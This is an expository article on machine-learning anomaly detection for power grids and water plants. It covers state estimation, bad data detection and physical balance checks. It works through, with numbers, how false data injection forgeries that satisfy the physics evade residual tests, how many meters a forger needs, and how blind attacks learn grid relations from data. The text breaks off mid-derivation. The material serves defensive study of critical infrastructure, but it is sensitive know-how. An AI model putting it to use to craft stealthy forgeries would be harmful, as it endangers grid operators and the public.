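# Machine-learning anomaly detection in power grids and industrial plants, and how it differs from computer vision

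## What the detector sees, and how that differs from an image

Anomaly detection in power grids and industrial plants means finding sensor readings that do not fit the way the installation normally behaves. A bad reading may come from a worn-out meter, a network error, or someone who forged it to mislead the control room. Grids, water works and factories are all cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes that computers measure and control over a network. Operators have long checked their readings against fixed limits and physical formulas. More recently, researchers have proposed machine learning, mostly because fixed rules have trouble capturing the data. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* that the evidence from a grid arrives in many forms and at many speeds, and that its meaning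 often changes with the operating mode.

Much of what researchers know about fooling learned models comes from computer vision, where a model labels pictures. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* that the vast majority of this security research dealt with images, and early work on power grids largely borrowed its techniques. Some of this research applies to a substation or a water tank, but much of it does not, partly because a reading reaches the detector differently from the way a picture reaches a vision model.

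### From the sensor to the control room

A flow sensor on a water main, for example, sends its readings to a field controller, a small industrial computer near the equipment. Engineers call this computer a programmable logic controller (PLC) or, at a remote site, often a remote terminal unit (RTU). It compares each reading with a target and adjusts a valve or pump without waiting for anyone in the control room. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such control loops. "Operational technology" means computers that run physical equipment.

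The reading then travels to the control centre through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A control server polls the field controllers at set intervals, for which NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples. Between polls, the server also receives urgent alarms from the field. It displays the value on the operator's screen, and the historian, a database of past readings, stores it. The control centre also handles alarms for the whole system and can send new targets to the field.

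Power grids also have a faster data stream from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report voltage and current with precise time stamps up to 120 times a second. Grid operators also run state estimation, which calculates the most likely voltages and angles across the network from redundant, noisy measurements. They pair it with bad data detection, which rejects measurements that fit the estimate too poorly.

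An intruder can alter a reading at several points on this path, which is often weakly protected. In February 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that many operators still use old industrial protocols with no basic authentication or integrity checks, MeriTalk reported. Without these checks, an intruder can impersonate a device or change a message in transit. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for over two decades. Some operators instead keep the old protocol and "wrap" it, adding a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network. This protects only the stretch that the gateway covers, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*.

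### Where the detector sits and what happens to its alarm

A learned detector can be placed almost anywhere along this path. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, a December 2025 guide by the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and several partners, covers each level of a plant in turn. Some modern field controllers run small, pre-trained models to look for local anomalies. A level up, models read SCADA data and alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble. Others use data from the historian, or a copy of the data in the business network, where analysts can combine it with ordinary computer logs.

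Research papers often assume that the detector runs in the control centre. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical arrangement, in which a gateway first discards any reading that breaks rules written by engineers, and the model classifies the rest. A forged reading therefore has to get past both the rules and the model. Testing the model alone, with readings that the gateway would have discarded, shows very little about how the installation would respond.

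The alarm normally goes to a person. CISA and its partners advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and they want operators trained to check a model's output against another source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. The operator's response depends on the cause of the alarm. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a sudden spike from a slammed valve, which may require an immediate safety trip (an emergency shutdown), with a slowly drifting sensor, which may call for recalibration over several hours. A detector that outputs only "attack" or "normal" leaves the operator to work out which of these it has found.

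### Training, scores and thresholds

To train a model is to adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, until its output fits a set of examples. The most familiar kind of model is the classifier. Each example x comes with a label y, and training looks for the parameters θ that make the total error small:

minimise over θ: Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's output for example i, and the loss function L measures how wrong that output is. Image recognition models are usually trained this way, on large collections of labelled pictures. A classifier for a grid would need readings labelled "normal" and "attack". Zografopoulos and colleagues say its main weakness is that the training examples determine what it can recognise, so it may fail on an unfamiliar attack or a new operating state.

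A normal-only detector needs no labelled attacks. One common design, the autoencoder, squeezes each set of readings x into a shorter summary and then rebuilds it as x̂. Training on ordinary operation makes the rebuilding accurate for ordinary readings. The error that remains serves as the anomaly score:

e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which the designer derives from the errors on the training data. The score measures distance from what the model learned, not the probability of an attack, although a dashboard can easily make it look like one.

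Zizzo and colleagues built a small detector that shows the whole chain. Their data came from SWaT, a water treatment testbed, and they used only its first stage: a tank with an inlet valve, two pumps that drain it, a flow sensor and a level sensor. They trained a neural network for sequences (an LSTM) on normal operation to predict the next state of the tank. The gap between prediction and observation is the residual, r. Single residuals are noisy, so the detector adds them up over a sliding window of the last 100 values and counts only the part that exceeds the usual error:

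C_t = C_(t−1) + max(0, r_t − μ − σ)

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the residuals on the training data. A matching sum tracks errors in the other direction. If μ is 0, σ is 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.3 at every step, the sum grows by 0.2 a step and passes 1.5, the upper threshold they chose for the flow sensor, at the eighth step. The detector caught all three attacks in the stretch of data they examined: one to overflow the tank, one to burst a pipe and one to run the tank dry. At the chosen flow thresholds, it would also have raised two false alarms on its own training data. The test illustrates the method, but one tank and three attacks are too few to measure how well it works in general.

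The example also shows why plant detectors analyze readings together. A tank that stays half full after an hour with the inlet open and both pumps off is anomalous, even though half full is a normal level. A simple limit check on the level sensor can't detect this kind of contextual anomaly, in which a reading is possible in itself but wrong given the other readings or the time.

### The adversarial example in vision

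An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a learned model misjudge it. According to Li and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a deep neural network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network with a different structure and training data.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, give the standard definition. For a picture x₀ and a classifier f, the attacker looks for the smallest change r that alters the answer:

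minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x₀ + r) ≠ f(x₀)

Alternatively, the attacker fixes a maximum size for r and makes the model as wrong as possible within that limit. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for some measure of size, and vision researchers mostly use one of three. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L0 is the number of pixels changed.

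All of these numbers stand in for human perception, on the reasoning that nobody will notice a change if the number is small enough. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2000-by-1000-pixel picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel in a corner is changed to green. That pixel has to change a lot, but it is only one of two million.

The definition rests on assumptions that don't hold for a plant: the attacker can see and edit every pixel, no physical law determines one pixel's value from the others, and the change only has to get past a person glancing at the picture.

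### Images and plant data side by side

The table draws on Zhang and colleagues for the rows on dependence and access, and on Li and colleagues for the time available.

| | Image classifier | Grid or plant detector |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | Two million pixels in the traffic-light picture | Two sensors in the water-tank example; hundreds of remote units in a large SCADA system |
| Dependence between inputs | No physical law links one pixel to another | Physical laws tie readings together, so one altered value can contradict the rest |
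| Dependence over time | A change of scene can change every pixel at once | Readings mostly move slowly, because machinery has inertia |
| Who can see and alter them | The attacker sees the whole picture and can edit any pixel | The attacker sees and edits only compromised sensors or links; the operator receives them all |
| What makes a change "unnoticeable" | The eye misses it | It obeys the physics within normal noise, passes bad data detection and looks plausible on the operator's screen |
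| Time available | For a stored picture, as long as the attacker likes | One sampling period: a fraction of a second for a PMU, seconds or a minute for SCADA |
| Labelled attacks available | Researchers can generate them from any labelled picture | Few real ones; many public datasets come from simulations or laboratories |
| Cost of a false alarm and of a miss | One wrong label either way, harmless in a photo album and dangerous in a car | False alarm: distracted operators, needless downtime. Miss: unsafe operation, damaged equipment |

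The row on dependence is the most important. Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, but an image isn't rejected when one of them breaks the pattern. Li and colleagues illustrate the contrast with three current meters at a junction, where the first reading must always equal the sum of the other two. If the meters read 100, 60 and 40 amperes, a forger who raises the second to 63 must also raise the first to 103 or lower the third to 37 to avoid a 3-ampere contradiction. Someone who controls only the second meter can do neither. The L0 measure, which counts how many values have changed, is therefore misleading here, though it suits images, because a large change to a single reading is about the easiest forgery to catch. Zografopoulos and colleagues likewise report that perturbations made by a standard image method trigger bad data detection before they fool a grid detector often enough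 to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues say that power data must change slowly because of inertia, while Zizzo and colleagues warn that a grid can change too fast for a human to react. Both can be true, since a few seconds is long enough for a meter to take many readings but leaves a person little time to read a screen and decide. The range of a power reading also shifts over months with the season and the operating schedule, whereas a pixel always lies between 0 and 255.

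Plant managers can draw on data from every sensor, as *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning* (2025) notes, whereas an intruder has to break into scattered devices or links. But defenders have few labelled examples of attacks. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the shortage of real grid data to security, privacy and regulatory constraints, and advises caution with results from public datasets for that reason.

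### Three constraints

Li and colleagues condensed the attacker's difficulties into three constraints:

- Knowledge constraint: the attacker has no access to the model, and cannot know the values of sensors that they have not compromised.
- Physical constraint: the altered readings must still satisfy the physical relations of the system.
- Time constraint: the attacker must finish within one sampling period of the sensors.

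An adversarial example that meets the physical constraint and alters only the sensors under the attacker's control is a constrained adversarial example.

Li and colleagues stated the constraints for the attacker, but each also applies to the defender. The defender does not know which sensors an intruder controls or what the next attack will look like. Real meters are noisy, so the defender's physical checks must tolerate small inconsistencies, and a forger can hide within that tolerance. The detector must produce a result before the next reading arrives, or at least soon enough for someone to act on it. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may fail to meet the strict timing that some plants require.

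Researchers disagree about how much protection the constraints give, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has a substitute dataset, such as published historical data, and can work out the linear relations among the compromised sensors by watching them. Zizzo and colleagues assume complete knowledge of both the detector and the tank. They concede that this is a very strong attacker, but argue that anyone planning more than a crude attack on a plant would have to understand the process anyway. The time constraint is also weaker than it seems, because it limits only the forging of each reading. A grid runs for years, and Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that an intruder can spend a long time observing before forging anything. Li and colleagues found in simulation that attacks within all three constraints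 still worked.

Zhang and colleagues also require an attack on a plant to have an impact, meaning that it must change a valve, a breaker or an operator's decision as well as fool the model. This requirement has no counterpart in vision, where an attack on an image classifier succeeds once the label is wrong.

### Faults, unusual days and attacks

A tank's level reading can show the same flat line for different reasons. The sensor may have jammed and need repair. The crew may have shut the inlet and the pumps for maintenance, so the level really is constant and no action is needed. Or an intruder may be repeatedly sending an old value while the tank fills, which requires an emergency response.

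Zografopoulos and colleagues write that physics-based monitoring can detect abnormal behaviour but often cannot tell whether an attack, a failure, a misconfiguration or environmental stress caused it. They recommend looking for mismatches between the control network and the physical process, such as a valid command followed by an implausible physical response, or a device that reports a state its measured behaviour contradicts. This helps, but network activity can also mislead anyone who ignores the physical readings, because a genuine grid disturbance can set off bursts of traffic and repeated control attempts that look like an intrusion.

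Even sorting attacks by their visible behaviour is much harder than flagging them. Kampourakis and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the SWaT dataset, whose labels distinguish only attack from normal. It reached a macro F1 of 85.44% at telling the two apart (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged over the classes). The score fell to 37.84% when the classifier also had to name the kind of behaviour, such as a drift, a spike or an oscillation. The researchers created the behaviour labels with their own formulas, so the exact size of the drop depends on their definitions.

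Unusual but legitimate operation is probably the most awkward case for a detector trained only on normal data, because the detector flags any readings that differ from that data. A heat wave, a line out of service or a new solar farm can all produce such readings. Engineers call a lasting change drift, and they usually retrain the model on recent readings to account for it. Someone first has to establish that those readings are genuine, because retraining on readings forged by an intruder would teach the model to treat them as normal.

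## Writing down the physical laws the readings must obey

The current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out, so the readings from three current meters there must balance. A whole grid has hundreds of such rules, and state estimation applies them all at once. Power engineers developed it, along with bad data detection, to cope with noisy and broken meters. The same mathematics shows which forged readings contradict the physics and which don't, so it is worth working through before training any model.

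### State estimation and the residual test

The state of a grid consists of the voltages at its buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Because the voltage alternates, it has both a magnitude and a phase angle at each bus. The phase angle measures how far the bus's voltage wave is ahead of the wave at a reference bus. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. Control centres mostly receive measurements of power flows rather than angles, so they have to calculate the state from the readings.

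The simplest version uses a linear approximation, which engineers call the DC model even though it describes an ordinary AC grid. It assumes that voltage magnitudes stay at their normal value, that lines lose no power and that angle differences are small. The readings then follow

z = Hx + e

Here z holds the m readings, x holds the n unknown angles and e is the noise. The measurement matrix H has one row per meter, and its entries depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

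A grid normally has more readings than unknowns, and because of the noise no x fits them all exactly. Weighted least squares picks the x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (z_i − H_i x)² / σ_i²

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise in meter i, so that accurate meters count for more. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

with W a diagonal matrix of the values 1/σ_i². Anyone implementing this from the literature should check the definition of W. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, call it the covariance matrix of the noise, which is actually its inverse and would give the noisiest meters the most weight.

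The residual r = z − Hx̂ is the part of the readings that the fitted state can't explain. If the noise is Gaussian and H is correct, J(x̂) follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, as Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*. Fitting the state uses up n readings' worth of information, which leaves m − n independent checks on the fit. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate, looks up the matching chi-squared value and flags bad data when J(x̂) exceeds it. Many papers instead compare the plain length ‖z − Hx̂‖ with a threshold, but the chi-squared value applies to that length only if each reading has first been divided by its noise level.

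After an alarm, the software typically removes the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected spread, then estimates again. This works well for isolated errors, but when several errors are correlated, a good reading can have the largest residual.

### A loop of three buses

Consider three buses joined in a triangle, with a flow meter on each line. Give every line a susceptance of 1 (susceptance is how much power a line carries for a given angle difference), so that each flow simply equals the difference between two angles. With bus 3 as the reference, its angle is zero and the model becomes

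z12 = θ1 − θ2, z13 = θ1, z23 = θ2

With three readings and two unknowns, there is one check. Adding the first and last equations gives z12 + z23 = z13. If the lines have different susceptances, each flow must first be multiplied by its line's reactance, the reciprocal of the susceptance. The true flows in this example are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Readings (z12, z13, z23) | Fitted flows | Length of residual | Estimated θ1, θ2 |
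|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| z12 raised by 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.6, 0.1 |
| z12 raised and z23 lowered by 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.6, 0.5, −0.1 | 0 | 0.5, −0.1 |

Raising z12 alone breaks the loop rule, since 0.6 + 0.2 is not 0.5. If the meters are equally accurate, least squares spreads the mismatch of 0.3 evenly and moves each reading by 0.1. The residual is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with length √0.03, or about 0.17.

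Whether this sets off an alarm depends on the noise. If the noise in each meter has a standard deviation of 0.05, J is 0.03 / 0.0025 = 12. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate with one degree of freedom is 6.63, so the alarm goes off. A change of less than about 0.22 in a single reading would usually go undetected. The three residuals are also equal in size, so the operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is responsible.

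Raising z12 and lowering z23 by the same amount still satisfies the rule, because 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The residual is zero, as it was for the genuine readings. The control room now has the wrong angle for bus 2, and its screen shows power running backwards on the line between buses 2 and 3.

Losing a reading can do as much damage as forging one. If any of the three meters drops out, only two readings remain for two unknowns, so every pair of values fits perfectly and the residual is always zero. *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Pan, Teixeira and colleagues, 2017) therefore analyses attackers who block some readings and forge others.

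### Why a consistent forgery passes

The successful forgery matches what the meters would have shown if the angle at bus 2 had really fallen by 0.3. In matrix terms, the forger added a = Hc to the readings, where c is the false change in the state. In the loop, c = (0, −0.3) and Hc = (0.3, 0, −0.3).

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any grid under the DC model. Substituting the forged readings into the least-squares formula gives

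x̂_forged = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

r_forged = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

In the basic form of false data injection, the estimate is wrong by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the forged ones pass too. Lowering the threshold only produces more false alarms on genuine readings.

A forger can also combine the two kinds of change. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) describe such "generalized" attacks, in which the inconsistent change is small enough to stay within the error that operators already tolerate.

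### How many meters a forger needs

A forger can rarely alter every meter, and a = Hc must be zero at the meters they can't alter. The residual is r = Sz, where S = I − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, so adding a to the readings leaves the residual unchanged if Sa = 0. Because S has rank m − n, this condition amounts to m − n independent equations. A forger who controls k meters can choose k entries of a. If k > m − n, there are more unknowns than equations, so a nonzero solution exists whichever meters they control. In the loop, m − n is 1, so the forger needs two meters, and any two will do.

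The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can make a grid look much safer than it is. Liu and colleagues ran simulations on standard test grids, including one with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. That grid has 299 unknown angles, so the guarantee only applies to a forger with at least 824 meters. Yet 10 well-chosen meters were usually enough to set one angle to a false value of the forger's choice. So few are enough because H is mostly zeros. Changing the angle at one bus affects only the flows on its own lines and the power balance at that bus and its neighbours.

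Whether a forgery is possible therefore depends heavily on which meters are compromised. When Liu and colleagues picked 30% of the meters at random, a forgery was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on a 118-bus grid.

Additional meters make forgery harder. In the loop, customers at bus 2 draw 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 before the forgery and appear to draw 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 after it. If that bus had a meter, its reading would be inconsistent with the false flows unless the forger altered it too. With four readings and two unknowns, any forger must alter at least three meters.

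In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and colleagues calculated the fewest meters an intruder would have to alter to forge each reading in a simulated network with 14 substations. About a third of the readings took only three or four meters in total. Another third took six to ten, and the rest took more than 20 or could not be forged at all. Adding every possible meter raised these numbers, but every reading that could be forged before still could be. One remote terminal unit usually collects all the readings in a substation, so an intruder may need fewer break-ins than meters.

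### What changes in the full AC model

Real power flow is not linear. The AC model replaces Hx with a function h(x), and its state includes voltage magnitudes as well as angles:

z = h(x) + e

If we ignore losses and hold voltages at 1, the flow on each line of the loop is the sine of the angle difference between its two ends. Shifting the angle at bus 2 from 0.2 to −0.1 should move the reading on the line between buses 1 and 2 from 0.296 to 0.565. A forger who uses the linear rule and adds 0.3 gets 0.596. The error of 0.03 is smaller than the noise, so this forgery would probably pass. For a shift three times as large, the linear rule gives a reading of about 1.2 on a line that can't carry more than 1.

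An exactly consistent AC forgery has the form a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*). Unlike Hc, this depends on the present state of the grid, so the forger must also know the approximate voltages at the time. A forgery built from the linear model is not fully consistent under AC estimation and will be detected if c is too large (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015, *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*).

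Even a very large linear forgery may go undetected. Teixeira and colleagues tried linear forgeries on real control-room software with a nonlinear estimator, running on their simulated network. They targeted the flow on a line between two substations, nominally 260 MW. When they falsified that one meter, the software caught and removed the reading once the error exceeded 30 MW. When they altered seven readings consistently, an error of 150 MW raised no bad-data alarm. At 200 MW the estimator stopped converging, which an operator would presumably notice. As the forgery grew, the software that checks for dangerous equipment outages also issued more warnings, from 2 to 27, so operators might well have reacted, though to a false picture of the grid.

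There is no general guarantee that the AC residual will reveal an attack or that it will miss one. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) notes that nobody can work out the residual after an attack analytically, so researchers have to simulate it.

The AC equations also limit where a forgery can happen. According to *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility* (2025), the voltages on the boundary of the falsified area must stay the same, and so must the total power that the area generates and consumes. A forger who invents demand at one bus therefore has to remove it from others nearby. Liang and colleagues showed on a simulated 24-bus grid that moderate false shifts of this kind could mislead the operator into rescheduling generators and overloading a line. They capped the size of the shifts because an operator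 would be suspicious of a large departure from normal demand.

### How much a forger has to know

The theorem assumes that the forger knows H, which Liu and colleagues call a strong requirement because the information is normally available only in the control centre and changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages. But they also argued in 2009 against assuming that attackers can never get it, since an attacker might break into the control centre or trick an employee.

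Others consider the assumption unrealistic. The survey *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016) quotes Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad, who argue that a real attacker always has incomplete information. For example, they won't know the current position of every circuit breaker or transformer tap, and they can physically reach only a few facilities. Pan and colleagues calculated detection probabilities for attackers with an imperfect model and also found that knowledge of the grid matters a lot.

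However, a forger doesn't need to know all of H. Liang and colleagues assume the forger knows only a small area, including its connections and all its readings. Teixeira and colleagues proved a related result for the linear model. The same forgery still works if conditions change elsewhere in the grid without affecting the line flows the forger falsifies, so outdated knowledge of distant regions does little to stop the forger.

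The other solution is to learn the rules from data. Ordinary readings all satisfy z ≈ Hx, so they lie close to the same n-dimensional subspace. In the loop, anyone who records enough sets of three readings will notice that z13 always equals z12 + z23, even without a map of the grid. Statistical methods can find such relations among the readings of hundreds of meters, and researchers call attacks that use these methods "blind".

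Simulations suggest that these attacks can work. In one setting in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020), the AC residual test caught only 20% of forgeries learned from past readings, and longer records helped the attacker. The attack in *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) used PMU data instead of line parameters. In one AC test, it moved the estimated angle at a bus from 2.7 to 10.5 degrees and barely changed the estimates at neighboring buses, though the paper leaves large attacks on AC estimation to future work.

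Blind attacks also have demanding requirements. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* lists four conditions that make them less effective: too few normal samples, access to only some of the meters, inaccurate old data and drift. Islam and Takiddin (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, warn that studies overstate what an attacker can do if they ignore restricted access.

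An attacker probably does not have full knowledge of a national grid. Good knowledge of the area around a few compromised substations is much more plausible, and it is enough for many forgeries. A defender who relies on keeping H secret is therefore taking a considerable risk.

The defender's one advantage is knowing how the grid is wired. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that attacks become hard to tell from normal variation if attacker and defender both apply statistics to the same readings. It proposes checking consistency around the loops of the network, which works even when the operator lacks precise line parameters. Operators can also look for unusually small residuals, or change line reactances so that an attacker's copy of H goes out of date.

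### Flow and level balances in a water plant

Readings from a water plant must obey conservation of mass instead of the power-flow equations. If every pipe at a junction is full and has a meter, the total flow in must equal the total flow out, as with electric current. If water can also leave through an unmetered branch, the main flow must be at least the sum of the metered branch flows.

Li and colleagues wrote down such rules for the SWaT testbed in their *ConAML* study. They found three that cover its seven flow sensors:

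- FIT301 ≤ FIT201
- |FIT401 − FIT501| ≤ ε₁
- |(FIT502 + FIT503) − (FIT501 + FIT504)| ≤ ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are tolerances for noise. Every normal sample in the dataset satisfied the rules, and the testbed's managers confirmed the rules. Checking rules like these takes very little computation, but they vary in strength. The second ties two sensors' readings closely together, while the first only limits how high FIT301 can read, so no rule on the list prevents someone from lowering that reading.

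None of the three includes a tank, where the balance extends over time. The level at time t is the starting level plus all the net inflow since then, divided by the area A of the tank:

level_t = level_0 + (Δt / A) · Σ (inflow − outflow)

Suppose a tank has an area of 2 square metres, with 3 cubic metres of water an hour flowing in and 1.8 flowing out. The level must rise by 0.6 metres an hour, or 10 millimetres a minute. If an intruder freezes the level reading, it will differ from the calculated level by 10 millimetres after one minute and 100 after ten. If the intruder also lowers the inflow reading to 1.8, the calculated level stays constant too, and the check detects nothing because, as with a = Hc, the false readings are physically possible.

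Unlike the grid test, the tank balance accumulates errors from the flow meters. If the inflow meter reads 1% too high, the calculated level gains 15 millimetres an hour, or 36 centimetres a day. The engineer has to restart the sum regularly or allow a wide tolerance, and both make a slow forgery harder to detect. A neural network trained to predict the tank's level has to learn roughly the same balance from examples, so an engineer may do better to write the formula down and use the network for whatever the formula doesn't explain.

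### What the physics leaves undecided

These checks need no examples of attacks, and the operator usually has the information to build them. They rule out most careless forgeries, including the typical adversarial example from image research. But in a grid with n unknowns, the DC model leaves an n-dimensional subspace of changes to the readings that pass the checks. For the 300-bus test grid, that means 299 independent ways to falsify the state, which can be combined in any proportion.

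Some of these false states would look absurd to anyone who knew the grid. In the loop, demand at bus 2 jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 between one poll and the next. The DC model's equations allow this, but it is hardly believable if bus 2 serves a small town at three in the morning. A detector trained on past readings can add this knowledge, because those readings show which physically possible states occur, when, and in what order. Chen and colleagues give the same reason for the growing interest in machine learning here.

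Forgeries are hardest to detect when a large error in the state has little effect on the readings. For example, if a bus connects to the rest of the grid only through high-reactance lines, a false angle there barely changes the flows. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* studied forgeries of this kind on simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses, assuming an attacker with plenty of historical data. The forgeries evaded the residual test and several learned detectors, including an autoencoder and an LSTM, because the changes were about the size of ordinary measurement noise.

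## Preparing data that are sparse, correlated and changing

A detector can learn from past readings which physically possible states are plausible, but only if the readings cover those states. A plant sensor read every second produces 86,400 values a day, but most of them nearly repeat the previous value. Many parts of a grid have no meter, and readings taken in summer will differ from those taken the following winter.

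### Too few meters

Distribution grids, which carry power from substations to streets, usually have fewer live readings than unknowns, unlike high-voltage transmission grids. Engineers call a grid observable if its readings determine the state uniquely. In the linear model, this requires at least n readings, placed so that the n columns of H are linearly independent.

*Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (Mamudi, Stiasny and Cremer, 2026) simulates a standard medium-voltage network with 15 buses. The network has 28 unknowns (a voltage magnitude and an angle at every bus except the reference) but only 17 real readings. Many different states fit those readings perfectly, leaving no mismatch for the residual test to check. A neural network would still output an estimate, but when the readings cannot distinguish two states, the estimate mostly reflects which state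 was more common in the training data.

Engineers usually fill in missing loads with pseudo-measurements, which are estimates based on past consumption or the type of customer. Mamudi and colleagues added 20, enough to calculate the state. Pseudo-measurements are much less accurate than meters, so the estimator gives them little weight. This works reasonably well if they are right on average. When they were 30% too low, a range that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it only 30% of the time. The estimator's calculated uncertainty didn't change, because it depends on the assumed spread of the errors, not their average.

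Many of the unmonitored points have smart meters, but their data arrive too late for the control room to use. De La Varga, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability*, trained a neural network to predict these late readings from the few live ones, then ran ordinary state estimation on the predicted and live readings together. On a simulated 30-bus grid, the errors were 45–68% lower than when a network predicted the state directly, without the power-flow equations. Also training the network on the error of the final estimate reduced the voltage error by up to another 15% on average.

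Pseudo-measurements make it possible to calculate the grid's state, but they don't give the operator the independent checks that real meters would. A pseudo-measurement computed from live readings contains no new information about the present. If one of those readings is forged, the pseudo-measurement changes with it and may appear to confirm the forgery. A pseudo-measurement based only on past consumption avoids this problem, but it can't show that today's consumption is unusual. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025), which protects the estimate against wrong assumptions about pseudo-measurements, therefore allows for a separate detector of bad or forged data.

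### Slow, unsynchronised and missing readings

SCADA typically collects one measurement every 2 to 4 seconds and a PMU 30 a second, according to the US Department of Energy's *North American Synchrophasor Initiative (NASPI) Program Information*. With a SCADA reading every 4 seconds, no model can track an oscillation with a period shorter than 8 seconds. An oscillation that repeats exactly once a second would look like a flat line, because every reading would fall at the same point in its cycle. Interpolating between readings can't recover it. SCADA data are therefore better suited to detecting lasting inconsistencies, and detecting fast disturbances requires PMU data.

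Readings in the same SCADA snapshot may also come from slightly different moments. Suppose the flow on a line is rising by 5 MW a second and the control centre reads the meters at its two ends 3 seconds apart. The readings will differ by 15 MW although both meters are right. A model trained on such data may learn to tolerate the mismatch, which would let an attacker falsify a reading by up to 15 MW without being detected. If the training data contain few rapid changes in flow, the model will raise false alarms during the next one.

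Mismatched time zones cause larger errors. NASPI (2020), a North American initiative on PMU technology, notes that grid owners usually stamp SCADA readings in local time, whereas PMUs use universal time (UTC). Joining the two without conversion can shift one series by hours, and an hour of local time repeats when clocks go back in autumn. Engineers should convert all timestamps to UTC before training and compare values over a window at least as long as the polling delay.

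Filling in missing values takes more judgement. Repeating the last value is easy, but it produces a flat line that looks like a jammed sensor or a replayed recording. Drawing a straight line to the next value uses a reading that a live detector would not have yet, so test results overstate how well the detector would work in live use.

A better method infers a missing value from others correlated with it. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (Jacquod, Pagnier and Gauthier, 2026) used linear regression to predict a grid's five largest loads from the remaining loads. On synthetic data, the error was below one ten-millionth of a load's normal spread for Spain and Germany, and up to 0.05 of the spread for Switzerland. On real readings from the Swiss grid operator for January and July 2015, it was about 0.25 of the spread.

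Jacquod and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the real readings and a smaller training set. The synthetic result is also suspiciously good, because a linear formula can be that accurate only if each missing load is almost exactly a weighted sum of the others, which is unlikely for real towns and factories. The method is still useful, because the line flows calculated from the real-data estimates were rarely off by more than 10%. But it failed for generators. Predicting the output of the largest German generator from simultaneous readings worked only slightly better than guessing, since output depends on contracts, the operator's instructions and the type of plant.

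The detector should receive a flag marking each filled-in value, whatever method produced it, and the designer should not count that value as evidence that the sensor is behaving normally. An attacker may also have caused the gap in the data.

### Neither independent nor identically distributed

Standard machine-learning methods assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that one example gives no information about the value of another, and that all examples, including data the model receives in use, come from the same probability distribution. A shuffled collection of unrelated photographs comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, but plant readings violate both parts of it.

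Independence fails because a tank can't empty in a second. The correlation between one reading and the next, r, is often close to 1. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor r with each further step, then the variance of the average of n readings is approximately

(σ² / n) · (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ² / n) · (1 + r) / (1 − r)

For independent readings the variance would be σ² / n. The correlated readings therefore determine the average only as well as this many independent ones:

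n_eff = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

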